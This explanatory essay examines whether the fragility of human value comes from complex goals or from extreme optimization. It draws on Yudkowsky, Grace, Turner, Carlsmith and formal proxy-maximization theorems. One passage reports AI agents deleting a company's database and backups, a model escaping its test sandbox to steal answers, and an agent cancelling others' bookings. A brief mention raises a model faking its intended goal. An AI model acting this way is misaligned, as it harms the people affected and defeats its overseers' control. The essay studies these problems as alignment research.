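# Whether the Fragility of Human Value Comes from Complex Goals or from Extreme Optimization

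## The argument that one missing value ruins the future

The fragility of value is the thesis that a small error in a description of human values can remove almost all the value from a future shaped by that description. It belongs to AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people actually want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published its best-known statement in 2009. If he is right, a powerful AI whose goals nearly match human values could be about as bad as one whose goals are unrelated to them.

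People who take the thesis seriously disagree about what causes the damage. Some say that humans care about so many things that anyone who tries to write them all down will leave something out. Others say that a powerful optimizer pushes whatever the description leaves unspecified to an extreme. Most versions of the argument combine the two explanations, which is usually harmless, but the difference matters when someone asks what goal would be safe to give an AI.

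### Targets, proxies and maximizers

The usual illustration is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. His bread, his wine and then his daughter turned to gold. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, stress that nobody tricked him. He got what he asked for, and he could not list in advance all the restrictions his wish needed.

Midas's wish is a target, meaning the goal that a system actually pursues. His standard of judgment was wider, since he also wanted to eat and he loved his daughter. A target that stands in for someone's true values and differs from them is a proxy. Most proxies are sensible, because what they stand for is hard to measure. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) gives the examples of test scores for education, step counts for health and GDP for welfare. Each captures some attributes, meaning measurable aspects of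 the world that someone cares about, and omits others. Neth calls such a proxy a subset proxy.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy stops tracking what it measured once somebody optimizes it. Neth imagines an academic department that sets out to maximize its number of publications. At first its research improves too. But time is limited, and the count doesn't depend on whether a paper is original or significant, so the department eventually floods journals with variations of the same paper, and its research gets worse as the count keeps rising.

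A maximizer, an agent that chooses whichever achievable outcome scores highest on its target, takes this as far as it can go. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips.

Midas's gift applies one rule without exceptions, but it doesn't maximize the quantity of gold. The Outcome Pump, from Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), better illustrates the worry about maximization. The Pump contains a small time machine that keeps resetting time until the outcome its user specified occurs. In Yudkowsky's example, your mother is inside a burning building, and you set the Pump to favor futures in which she is farther from the building's center. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky. If you forbid explosions, she falls out of a second-story window and breaks her neck. The Pump has no mind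 or malice. It favors futures that score well, including ones a human rescuer would never think of because people don't consider plans that would horrify them.

In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay because readers had taken it as a prediction that AI systems would fail to understand human values. His point was about what an AI's goal would have to include. A system could correctly predict that you would want your mother alive and still have a goal that depends only on her distance from the burning building.

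### Three minds with one value missing

Yudkowsky applied the same worry to the whole future in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claimed that the future will hold "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it have "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people criticize and revise their morals. He supported the claim with three imaginary minds.

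One agent has nearly all of human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It replays a single, highly optimized experience until the end of time, everywhere it can reach. Another knows which feelings humans enjoy most but does not care whether those feelings are about anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. A third has every human value except the value of subjective experience. It makes genuine discoveries, but no one is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that he does not quite know whether such an agent is possible, since consciousness still confuses him.

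The essay allows for good futures very unlike the present. Yudkowsky would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings who pursue pleasures he cannot imagine, and he thinks success looks like that. He expects a future that fails to inherit human values to be dull. Despite its reputation, the essay also allows that some values could be lost without ruining everything. "Not every single blow will shatter all value," he writes, though he claims that more than one possible blow would. A future without a sense of humor, for example, might be a real loss and still be good.

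Even a very capable mind would have no reason to put boredom back, because the repetition is a mistake only according to a value that the mind doesn't have. Yudkowsky grants that boredom is useful, but he doesn't think every successful mind would therefore end up with the human kind. An agent that wants good results has to explore, trying unfamiliar options in case one of them beats the best so far. Exploration uses resources, so an efficient agent does just enough of it and then spends most of its time on the best option it has found. The human taste for novelty for its own sake goes well beyond that, and he regards it as one particular thing that evolution happened to produce.

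### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky does not lay the argument out step by step in the essay, and he says that a full defense would draw on three quarters of his earlier posts. A reconstruction needs five premises:

1. Human values have many attributes, and a good number of these do not reduce to the others. (This concerns what a target would have to contain.)
2. The description that becomes the AI's target omits at least one of them. (This concerns the target.)
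3. A powerful agent optimizes that target. (This concerns the optimizer.)
4. Under that optimization the omitted attribute all but disappears. (This concerns the optimizer, given the gap in the target.)
5. Without the omitted attribute, the rest of the future is worth almost nothing. (This concerns the human standard of judgment.)

It follows that the future is worth almost nothing.

The case for many separate values rests mostly on introspection. Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value* (2016), borrows a list from the philosopher William Frankena that includes life, health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, novelty and good reputation. He argues against shortening the list by treating some items as means to others, for instance freedom as a means to happiness. An agent that can only nudge the world might well give people a little more freedom in order to make them happier, but a powerful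 one would skip the freedom and produce "a large number of brains set to maximum happiness". Under weak optimization, it is therefore hard to tell whether freedom is valued for itself or only as a means. So even the premise that people have many separate values, which looks like a plain fact about human psychology, gets some of its support from imagining a maximizer.

The standard reference for the step from omitting a value to losing it is a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which Neth also quotes. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) wrote that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. He called this the old story of Midas and the genie, in which "you get exactly what you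 ask for, not what you want".

The missing value is lost through competition for resources. Suppose people care about happiness and beauty, but a planner with a fixed budget aims only for happiness. Anything spent on beauty could buy more happiness instead, so the planner shifts spending until beauty gets nothing. Neth uses the same two values to examine a formal model in which omitted attributes do fall to their lowest possible level, but showing that people end up worse off overall requires further conditions.

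Russell wrote "often", and several critics have questioned how often his claim holds. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts that it is likely true when maximizing pushes the variables in the objective to unusual values, but questions whether it applies to systems that only need to set them to plausible ones. According to *AGI is likely to be cautious*, extremes are likely only if the agent knows its environment perfectly, which no real agent does. That condition seems too strong. The department that floods the journals lacks perfect knowledge of its environment, but it only needs to know that originality takes time. Uncertainty gives an agent reason to be careful with an attribute outside its target only if losing that attribute might hurt the target too.

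A reply to *On the fragility of values* raises a different objection to the same step, which is that an attribute can be absent from the goal and still plentiful in the result. People produce a great deal of carbon dioxide, for example, without trying to maximize it. This is true, but carbon dioxide is a by-product of things people do pursue, and an omitted attribute can survive when pursuing the target happens to produce it. Yudkowsky's point about exploration was that this protection is temporary, because a mind without boredom seeks novelty only while novelty helps it achieve its goal.

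The last premise, that losing one attribute makes the others worthless, probably deserves more scrutiny than it gets. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a decent number of people, including some of his friends, would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life of wonderful experiences with no contact with reality. They might change their minds on reflection, but for now they would not consider two of Yudkowsky's three ruined futures ruined. Whether a future is ruined therefore depends partly on whose values are used to judge it. Carlsmith also cites Katja Grace, who has written skeptically about the thesis and observes that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific ways of being slightly wrong. Leaving out boredom, reality or consciousness may do unusually great damage.

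### Why the cause matters

The argument requires both a goal that is missing a value and a powerful optimizer pursuing it. A person who never tired of one song would lack a little of the normal human boredom, but other people could still listen to whatever they liked. If something that controlled every resource within reach had the same quirk, the result would be one of the ruined futures Yudkowsky describes.

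Schneier and Raghavan describe three incidents from 2026 in which AI systems finished their tasks in ways that the people in charge had not intended. An agent ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups. An unreleased OpenAI model that was taking a hacking test escaped its isolated environment and broke into another company to steal the answers. A third agent got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. These incidents are decent evidence that omissions are easy to make and that capable systems will find them, but very little evidence that one omission could ruin the future, since the harm was limited to a couple of companies and the people who lost their gym reservations.

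Carlsmith argues that much of the problem comes from imagining an agent that becomes dictator of the reachable universe and then optimizes it as hard as it can, which is frightening whether the agent is a machine or a human. Yudkowsky emphasizes the content of the goals. In his view, valuable things appear because some goal system that values them works to create them, so nothing else will create them once human values stop shaping the future. Carlsmith concedes part of this. Dividing the world among staple-maximizers and thumbtack-maximizers would remove the dictator, but it is not obvious how much better the result would be.

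Suppose someone asks an AI only to keep humans in existence, instead of describing human values. If descriptions go wrong because humans have so many values, this request should be much safer, because there is so little to specify. If the harm comes from optimization, the request may help little, because it omits nearly everything people care about besides survival, and a maximizer could push all of that to extremes. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* opens by sorting genies into kinds, and it lists those that "aren't very powerful or intelligent" separately from those for which no wish is safe. Its later statement, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality," may therefore not rule out short goals for weak genies.

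## Complexity, fragility and optimization pressure told apart

Yudkowsky warns that no wish smaller than an entire human morality is safe. "Smaller" could refer to several things, including the length of the wish, and people who argue over whether human values are complex often slip between these meanings.

### What "complex" can mean

Yudkowsky defines complexity of value as description length, specifically Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A million zeros have very low Kolmogorov complexity because a one-line program prints them, while a million coin flips have a high one because no program does much better than listing the results. His thesis is that an AI's goal would have to contain a lot of data for the AI to do acceptably well, assuming that it couldn't look at humans for more information afterwards. Because of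 that assumption, the thesis does not rule out a short instruction such as "find out what people want and do that."

He also sets aside short programs that nobody could or should run, such as one that might in principle pick out human values by re-running evolution until a species like ours appeared. That program would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species.

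Yudkowsky's general reason for expecting that human values have no short description is a counting argument. There are far fewer short strings than long ones, so most 1,000-byte strings have no shorter equivalent. He says that fewer than 1 in 1,024 of them can shrink to 990 bytes. That is true, but the fraction is actually below one in 10^23, because saving ten bytes means saving 80 bits. Still, the argument is weaker than it looks, because it applies to random strings and human values are not random. Many things that look complicated, such as the motions of the planets, turned out to have short descriptions. The counting argument mostly puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a simple formula for goodness. The record of such formulas, starting with Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce all value to pleasure, is better evidence.

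Yudkowsky thinks factual reasoning, unlike values, has a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simple and match the evidence. This core is so general that human brains, which natural selection shaped to find fruit trees and avoid snakes, could later work out general relativity. He doesn't expect morality to have a core like that. If it did, an AI that learned to handle a few moral problems well would probably handle new ones too.

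The number of independent attributes people care about is separate from the length of the description their goal needs. "Add up these million sensor readings" covers a million attributes in one line. "Contains a cat" is a single attribute, but nobody could write out the rule for it by hand. Yudkowsky's example of worthwhile happiness resembles the cat. Someone asks an AI to produce it, and the AI suggests a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When the person rejects this, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and then a human in a convincing simulation. Each rejection adds a fact that the earlier ones did not imply. You could call the result one attribute with a very long definition or a long list of attributes, which is probably why people confuse the number of attributes with the length of the description.

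Counting parts can also make a goal look more complex than it is. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a discussion of Yudkowsky's 2009 essay, one commenter brought up Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose scoring function had 8,000 parts. The commenter argued that you could throw them all away and still rebuild a program that plays as well, as long as you knew that its purpose was to win at chess. Human values might likewise be implementation details of something simpler. Another participant replied that if Deep Blue had feelings and enjoyed those 8,000 parts for their own sake, they would be its real goal, and losing them would be a disaster for it. The reply seems right about people, who do not usually value friendship as a means to something evolution selected for. But the commenter is still right that 8,000 parts can all follow from one short goal.

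"Complex" sometimes refers to a third thing, the number of attributes that a target leaves out. This number depends on how someone describes human values, so we can't work it out from the values alone. A person who cares about a thousand things might list them all, while a person who cares about two might forget one. Someone writing a longer list from memory is more likely to miss something, but we can't infer from the list's length how much harm the omission would do.

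### Fragility as sensitivity

Yudkowsky lists the fragility thesis as a separate proposition, which concerns how much value is lost when an AI's goal is misspecified. In his example, an exact specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes. An AI that has only 950 of them, and lacks the ones that require a conscious observer, may create 0% of the value instead of 95%.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, questioned both theses in a short post, *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019). The alignment researcher Alex Turner reviewed it in 2021 and thought that Grace and her commenters were arguing about an incomplete question. Turner treats fragility as a measure of sensitivity, namely how much worse the outcome of a situation would be, by human standards, if the motivations of the key actors changed a little. The answer depends on which changes you consider and on what he calls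 the dynamics, meaning everything else about how events unfold, such as how powerful the agent is, how it chooses between options and whether anyone can correct it.

A little notation makes this clearer. Let U be human values and T the target, and let W(T) be the world that results when an agent pursues T under some fixed dynamics. The error then costs

U(W(U)) − U(W(T)),

which is the value of the world that a correct target would have produced minus the value of the world that T produces. Values are fragile if some T that is close to U makes this cost nearly as large as it can be. The dynamics are hidden in W. Give the same flawed target to a maximizer and then to a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from its better options instead of always taking the best one, and W changes although U and T do not. Turner also imagines recommendation algorithms arriving in a society that already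 managed the effects of machine learning well. People there might have given up less of their attention to social media, so the same flaws in the algorithms would have cost them less.

This explains many misunderstandings about whether value is fragile. Someone who expects a single maximizer to seize control of the world says that it is, while someone who expects many partly aligned AI services to spread slowly through the economy says that it isn't. The two could still agree about what humans care about and how wrong the AIs' targets will be.

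Grace's own doubts were partly of this kind. She pointed out that the usual examples assume an AI that takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever. If people can still modify AI as it becomes a large part of the world, a lot depends on whether they correct its errors faster than its influence grows. Many powerful processes, including corporations and political competition, are already not aligned with broad human values, and law and social pressure continually restrain them. Grace found this situation fairly alarming, but she didn't think imperfectly aligned AI would obviously make it worse.

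Turner added that nothing in the thesis is specific to AI. Whatever shapes the future, whether humanity, an AI or benevolent aliens, has to favor some outcomes over others. When two sets of values call for incompatible actions, no one can fully satisfy both. Turner proved more generally that an agent with no idea which goal is the right one cannot guarantee that it will keep more than half of the achievable value. It follows that a future steered by nothing connected to human values will not be optimized for them. For the further claim that such a future would contain "almost nothing of worth," Turner relies on the competition for resources described earlier.

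### What counts as a small error

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, liked most of the review but wanted to remove the dynamics from the definition. He argued that a concept like fragility is useful because someone can study it once and reuse the answer in many scenarios, which isn't possible if every scenario needs its own analysis. He proposed asking under which measures of distance human values are fragile, and then which measure applies to a particular scenario. If one AI rapidly takes over, the relevant measure probably depends on which things the AI itself treats as similar. If AI-run companies gradually take over the economy, two outcomes might count as similar when they are equally profitable.

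He had argued in a comment on Grace's original post that "slightly wrong" has no meaning until someone says how to measure wrongness, and that two ideas that seem close to a human may be far apart in a neural network's representation of the world.

Turner mentions a mathematical bound that shows how much the harm from an error in the target depends on how the error is measured. Suppose the target and the true values never disagree by more than ε about any achievable outcome. A maximizer might overrate the outcome it picks by ε and underrate the truly best one by ε, so it can lose at most 2ε. If outcomes run from 0 to 100 and the disagreement never exceeds 3 points, the loss never exceeds 6. (For an agent that collects rewards over time, the bound applies at each step.) Measured this way, a small error causes only a small loss, even under unlimited optimization.

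Yudkowsky's ruined futures are consistent with the bound, because by this measure they come from enormous errors. The agent without boredom rates a future that repeats one experience forever near the top of the scale, while Yudkowsky rates it near the bottom. Measured by length, however, the two sets of values differ by only one item on a long list. When people say that a target is "almost right", they usually mean that most of the list is right.

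Some measures of the distance between values make the fragility question trivial. Ronny Fernandez, discussing a later essay by Grace with the forecaster Ege Erdil, suggested measuring the distance between two people's values by how much one would lose if the other's values determined the future of the universe. Both expected even their own values to be far apart by this measure. But if distance is defined as the loss, a small error can never cause a big loss, so fragility is false by definition, and the whole difficulty becomes getting close. For the fragility thesis to be informative, closeness has to be something you can assess in advance, such as the length of the missing description or the number of mistakes on a test.

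Turner asked Wentworth whether the question still needed some dynamics to be well defined. Wentworth answered with a more precise version that ignores how the agent affects the world and considers only world-states. The question is then whether, after a slight change to the true values, the states that score highest on the changed version also score close to the maximum on the original. Dynamics matter only because they limit which states are reachable. This limit amounts to a feasible set, the combinations of attributes that physics and resources allow. Turner said this was basically what he had in mind and might be a good start for research, though he hadn't decided whether there were good theorems to find.

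Wentworth also sketched a toy model that measures how quickly value falls in each direction from the best possible state. (The eigenvalues of the value function's matrix of second derivatives at that state give the steepness in each direction.) People care a great deal about the oxygen level in a room and hardly at all about the exact shade of the walls. An error in the agent's target therefore does little damage if the agent can change only the wall color, but an error of the same size could be fatal if it can change the oxygen. Wentworth warned that the model has many problems. One is surely that it describes value only near the best state, while the futures that worry Yudkowsky are far from it.

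Wentworth is right that nobody can say whether values are fragile without a measure of distance. But his version is about what happens at the highest-scoring state, so it assumes a maximizer, whereas a quantilizer usually ends up in a different state. To find out whether complex goals or extreme optimization causes the damage, we have to vary the optimizer while keeping the error the same, which Turner's version lets us do.

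### A phone number, a novel and a one-line goal

Yudkowsky explains fragility with the example of a phone number. Dialing nine of ten digits correctly does not connect you to someone who is 90% similar to your friend. You reach a stranger or nobody. The example also shows that fragility requires neither complexity nor an optimizer. A ten-digit number holds only about 33 bits of information, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question, and the telephone exchange doesn't maximize anything. One wrong digit ruins the call because phone companies assign numbers without regard to whether people with similar numbers resemble each other.

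The phone call analogy has two weaknesses when applied to the future. First, a call either reaches your friend or it doesn't, whereas Yudkowsky allows that a future without humor could still be good. Second, misdialing does little damage because you can hang up and try again, which was Grace's point about AI that people can still correct.

A novel is far more complex. At the usual estimate of about one bit per letter of English, half a million letters carry some 15,000 times as much information as the phone number. Yet a hundred typos would hardly bother a reader, because English is redundant and the surrounding words usually show what the author meant. Redundancy can make a description both longer and less fragile. The last digit of a payment card number, for example, helps catch mistakes. If you mistype any one digit, the number fails a simple check and the website asks you to try again.

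Even the novel is robust only to random typos. Someone who wanted to ruin a detective story with a single change would swap the murderer's name on the last page. The worst possible error can do far more damage than a random error of the same size, and most of the argument about AI depends on which kind to expect.

Optimization pressure makes the worst kind more likely. It is how far an agent shifts outcomes from what would have happened anyway toward the ones that score highest on its target. The phone exchange and a typist's slipping finger exert none. A paperclip maximizer exerts as much as it can, and it does terrible damage even though its goal fits on one line.

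The paperclip example doesn't prove that simple goals can be fragile. The paperclip goal leaves out nearly everything humans value, so the disaster comes from a very large error, and we can learn little from it about small ones. To see whether a simple goal is fragile, we would have to change it slightly and judge the result by the original goal. A maximizer that makes staples instead of paperclips produces a universe with almost no paperclips. That future is ruined by the paperclip maximizer's standards, even though the two goals differ by one word and neither is complex.

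### Carlsmith's definition

In August 2024, Carlsmith gave a general definition of value fragility that covers the staple case. It is the claim that when two agents' values differ slightly, a future optimized very intensely for one agent's values will, by default, be quite low in value according to the other's. If "differ slightly" is symmetric, the claim is too, and a slightly misaligned AI would find a future optimized for human values about as disappointing as humans would find one optimized for the AI's.

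Carlsmith's definition of fragility includes intense optimization, and he thinks the argument needs some degree of that intensity to work. So he and Turner don't mean quite the same thing by fragility. The phone number is a clear case of fragility on Turner's account but not a case at all on Carlsmith's, since nobody is optimizing.

Carlsmith first stated the definition in terms of values "on reflection", roughly the consistent values that someone would endorse after thinking them over under ideal conditions. He then distinguished fragility from the claim that people who start out with slightly different psychologies will still disagree somewhat after reflecting. Either claim could be true without the other. A wide range of people might converge on exactly the same values if they thought long enough, even though any slightly different values would still lead to a terrible future under extreme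 optimization. Or people might go on disagreeing forever, yet each be quite happy with a future optimized for another's values. If both claims hold, you should expect to dislike a future optimized for almost anybody else's values.

Fragility does not depend on reflection. If an AI fills the universe with paperclips when on reflection it would have preferred staples, humans lose just as much. Carlsmith therefore revises the claim to cover any two value systems that differ at least slightly, whether or not anyone would endorse them on reflection. He also defines a version for a world with many powerful agents, each with values slightly different from yours. He says he has not seen a very strong argument that such a world would be safer than one with a single ruler, though many people feel it would be. He notes one argument against this view, which is that agents who can make binding deals might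 merge their goals and act like a single agent.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, observes that if humans would still differ after reflection, "human values" covers a range of values. Even one person might reach different values depending on how they reflected. Grace concludes that a future shaped by an AI with values in that range would be no worse, in expectation, than one decided by some other human. This is a fair reply to the claim that an AI's values must match ours exactly. It is less reassuring if Carlsmith's two claims are both true, since a future decided by some other human might then be nearly worthless to you as well. Grace acknowledges this and says that anyone in that position has more general problems to worry about than AI.

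### The dispute over generated faces

Grace's best-known argument, in *But exactly how complex and fragile*, compares values with faces. She suggested describing a human face by hand, generating faces from the description, and comparing them with faces from a machine learning system. Leaving consciousness out of a description of value is like forgetting to mention nostrils when describing a face. A learned model will have flaws too, but it won't usually leave out a whole feature.

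Grace developed the comparison three years later. She wrote that Yudkowsky's examples show that "value is not resilient to having components of it moved to zero", which is an odd thing to call fragility and implies little about smaller changes. By the same reasoning, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face at all. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but Grace argued that a trained system doesn't. As evidence, she showed eight pictures, not selected for quality, from a website that generates portraits of nonexistent people. All eight had noses, though she admitted to having once seen a face there that was neon green goo.

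Grace named two ways a learned goal can differ from the intended one. A system trained on a limited number of examples won't fit the true function exactly. Training might also produce a system that has a quite different goal and only pretends to have the intended one, in which case its values could be almost anything. She thinks that if developers avoid the second problem, the remaining gap could be very small, and more data would shrink it. She also found it hard to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic, and questioned whether it would really be a disaster if an AI had a slightly different concept of justice or valued satisfaction a bit more relative to joy.

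Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered in a tweet: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He later explained that he had no quarrel with the idea that AI systems can work out what a face is. His objection was that if you ask one for the most face-like thing possible, the result isn't much like a human face. (He added that knowing a human concept is different from being able to aim an AI at it.)

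Several commenters thought that Soares had misunderstood how image generators work. The portraits on Grace's website came from a generative adversarial network, in which two neural networks are trained against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real photographs. To get a face, you feed random numbers to the generator, and nothing searches for the image with the highest possible score. One commenter tried the nearest equivalent to such a search by setting all the random numbers to zero, their most probable value, and got a normal human face.

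Soares's defenders replied that this was the most typical face, not the most face-like one. Finding the most probable essay doesn't help you write a very good one, they argued, because a language model's most probable essay may be a single word or one word repeated. You need a reliable measure of quality, and in a face network the discriminator plays that role. One of them predicted that the image with the highest discriminator score would look at least as strange as the psychedelic pictures people had made by optimizing images against older networks, but had not tested this. Related experiments support the prediction. When researchers optimize an image only to make a network's neurons fire, they tend to get noise and meaningless fine-grained patterns.

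A commenter on the other side replied that nobody who wants a good picture uses a discriminator alone. Diffusion models, the image generators that were replacing adversarial networks at the time, can combine a model that scores images with a model of what realistic images look like, and the combination works well. A planning system could likewise combine a model that scores how good outcomes are with a model of realistic plans. But the commenter conceded that increasing the scoring model's influence in such planners produces plans that score higher and are less and less realistic.

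Much of the disagreement arises because Grace and Soares are describing different things. Grace was talking about samples from a learned model, and Soares about the maximum of a learned score. A model can produce excellent images nearly every time and still give extremely high scores to a few absurd ones. Grace's evidence is about the average error, which is small in such a model, but the 2ε bound depends on the worst error, which is large.

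The rule for what counts as a human face is too long for anyone to write by hand, but a network learned it from examples well enough that people rarely notice a flaw. So complexity, in the sense of a long description, isn't enough to make something impossible to capture. This undercuts the simplest version of the worry, in which people must list their values and will inevitably forget one. It doesn't show that values are as learnable as faces. Fernandez and Erdil agreed that people can judge almost perfectly whether a picture looks like a face, but are much less reliable at judging whether a plan or a future is good. A system trained on those judgments might therefore learn what looks good to people rather than what is good.

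Wentworth had a similar argument with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, under Grace's first post. Shah expected that vision systems with richer data would learn roughly the human concept of a tree, and he asked why values should be different. Wentworth accepted the prediction about trees but did not expect it to hold for values, partly because nobody knows how to check whether a network's concept of value matches ours. They were asking different questions. Shah was predicting what would probably happen, while Wentworth thought a safety argument was useless if nobody could verify it. He compared relying on one to building the world's largest bridge by extrapolating from smaller ones without running a simulation.

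Erdil's main objection to the face comparison was about the stakes. If a face generator produces one monstrosity in a million, nobody is hurt, and its developers can fix the problem. But when one bad decision could be catastrophic, a low average error rate does not limit the damage. He thought you clearly wouldn't let an arbitrarily powerful optimizer rely on the face network's representation of a face.

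It is also disputed whether anyone has to build such an optimizer. One critic of Soares denied that agents normally try to maximize their own concepts. People want friends, but they don't go looking for whatever would most strongly trigger the part of their brain that recognizes a potential friend. The critic granted that a plan which triggered such a concept to the maximum would be very tempting to anyone who considered it, but thought that people won't find such plans and don't want to look for them. On this view, an AI could act on its learned values without searching for the strangest thing that satisfies them. A defender of Soares replied that staying close to familiar examples gives up quality for typicality. That is fine for faces, since a good picture of a face looks much like the faces in the training data, but it may not be fine for plans. He expected most good futures to look weird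 to us now, so a system that only proposes typical plans would rarely find them, and one that searches more widely would need a way of evaluating plans that stays reliable under the search.

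## How maximizing drives omitted values to extremes, and when that is harmful

Grace may be right that a learned model rarely leaves out a whole feature, but this section considers what happens when a target does. Russell remarked informally that an optimizer "will often" push the omitted variables to extreme values, but he didn't say which extreme they would reach or how much people would mind. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021; first presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2020) turned the remark into a mathematical model. In the model, omitted attributes fall as low as they can go. That may be a disaster, a small loss or no loss at all, depending on how low that minimum is and how much the person needs each attribute.

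### A robot with a budget

The person in the model cares about L attributes of the world and would always like more of each. A utility function U gives the value of any combination of them. The person can't change the world alone and relies on a robot, the paper's word for any AI agent, but can describe only J of the L attributes to it (J < L). The robot's target is a proxy that depends on those J attributes and increases with each of them.

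A state of the world is possible only if its cost stays within a fixed budget and no attribute falls below its minimum. The cost function C rises with every attribute. The robot starts from the present state and moves through possible states until the proxy is as high as it can get. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about its route.

They illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about four attributes: ad revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content, and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy,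 utility rises for a while, levels off, and then drops below its starting level. The same thing happens with every other pair of attributes. The best possible state has 5 of each attribute, which makes utility 20. A system that maximizes the sum of two attributes ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the others, which makes utility 14.1.

### Why nothing is left for an omitted attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved (Theorem 1) that if the robot settles in some final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. If the robot settled in a state where diversity, which its proxy omits, was still above its floor, it could reduce diversity slightly. The proxy score would stay the same, because it doesn't depend on diversity, but the change would free some resources. The robot could then use those resources to raise ad revenue a little. The new state would be within the resource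 limit and have a higher proxy score, so the original state couldn't have been the maximum.

The theorem holds for any J smaller than L. The omitted attribute ends up at its floor whether someone cares about two things and mentions one or cares about a million and mentions all but one.

Theorem 1 depends heavily on its assumptions, as one referee complained in the NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). The referee objected mainly to the assumption that utility and cost always rise with each attribute. For cost, this means that every attribute takes resources that the robot could use for something else, so the model has no by-products such as carbon dioxide. It also excludes any attribute that the robot needs. A factory manager who maximizes output and cares nothing for the workers' health still has to keep them well enough to work, because letting their health collapse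 would make output more expensive. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to that factory until the manager can replace the workers with machines. The workers' health has the same temporary protection that Yudkowsky described for novelty, and we can't use the theorem to predict which human values would lose that protection or when.

The proxy also has to keep rising without end. A robot whose task is to earn a thousand dollars and then stop has no reason to eliminate the last of the diversity.

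The earlier objection about perfect knowledge has less force against this model than it might seem. The model contains no uncertainty, but Neth points out that its results still hold if we replace the amount of each attribute with the amount the agent expects. However, Neth acknowledges that people might also care about how the risks are correlated, for instance whether two things are likely to go wrong together, and the expected amounts don't include that information.

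The theorem also covers a proxy that includes nothing the person cares about. Suppose a hospital's only goal is its patients' health, but it maximizes the number of appointments because the two have gone up together in the past. If good care takes time that could go to extra appointments, health is an omitted attribute and falls to its minimum. According to Neth, this helps explain why a correlation that held before anyone optimized the proxy can disappear afterwards.

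### When the fall does harm

An attribute at its floor isn't necessarily a problem, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note. In a simple example from Neth, a person's utility is x + 2y, x + y can be at most 5, and the robot's proxy is y. Each unit of x that the robot gives up allows one more unit of y, which adds twice as much utility. With floors at zero, the robot ends at x = 0 and y = 5. This is also the best possible outcome for the person, even though the proxy omits x, which the person cares about.

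Theorem 2 gives the condition under which trades like this eventually turn bad. For every utility level u, the set of states that are within the budget and have utility of at least u, ignoring the floors, must be compact. This means that the set includes its own edge and doesn't extend forever in any direction, so if you push the world far enough in any direction, it either exceeds the budget or has utility below u. Neth's example fails the condition because the robot can keep trading x for y indefinitely, and the person only gets happier.

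Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this condition is equivalent to a guarantee of harm. If it holds, then for any proxy that omits at least one attribute (J < L), and for any utility level u, however low, there is some level B such that full optimization leaves the person with utility of u or less whenever the floor of an omitted attribute is below B. If compactness fails, the guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

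To see why, we call a state acceptable if it is feasible and its utility is at least u. By compactness, some acceptable state has the highest proxy score. As in Theorem 1, slightly lowering an omitted attribute in that state frees resources to raise a counted one. If the floor is low enough to allow this step, the new state scores higher than every acceptable state. The robot's final state can't be acceptable, because it must score at least as high as the new state.

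Diminishing returns are the most natural reason for the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it, or (∂U/∂s)/(∂C/∂s), where s is the amount of the attribute. Compactness follows from three conditions. Each attribute's sensitivity must never rise as the attribute grows, and must shrink towards zero. An extra unit of any attribute must always cost at least some minimum amount. Utility and cost must each be a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. The robot then keeps increasing what the person already has plenty of by reducing something that is becoming scarce. The referee thought that requiring separate terms was incredibly strong and that the paper should have stated this requirement more prominently. The requirement excludes, for example, anyone who values a discovery only if somebody is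 there to appreciate it.

### How low the floor is

Neth argues that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because the theorem describes what would happen if some floor were low enough, and the actual floors might not be that low.

Neth's example uses two attributes, x for happiness and y for beauty. Utility is x + y, neither attribute can go below zero, and the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of an attribute uses up twice as much of the 20 as the last. The best possible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If the robot maximizes happiness alone, beauty drops to zero, where 2^y = 1, and happiness rises until 2^x = 19, at about 4.25. If the world began at (3, 3), utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If it began at (2, 2), utility rises from 4 to 4.25. The robot, the proxy and the final state are the same in both cases, and compactness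 holds in both.

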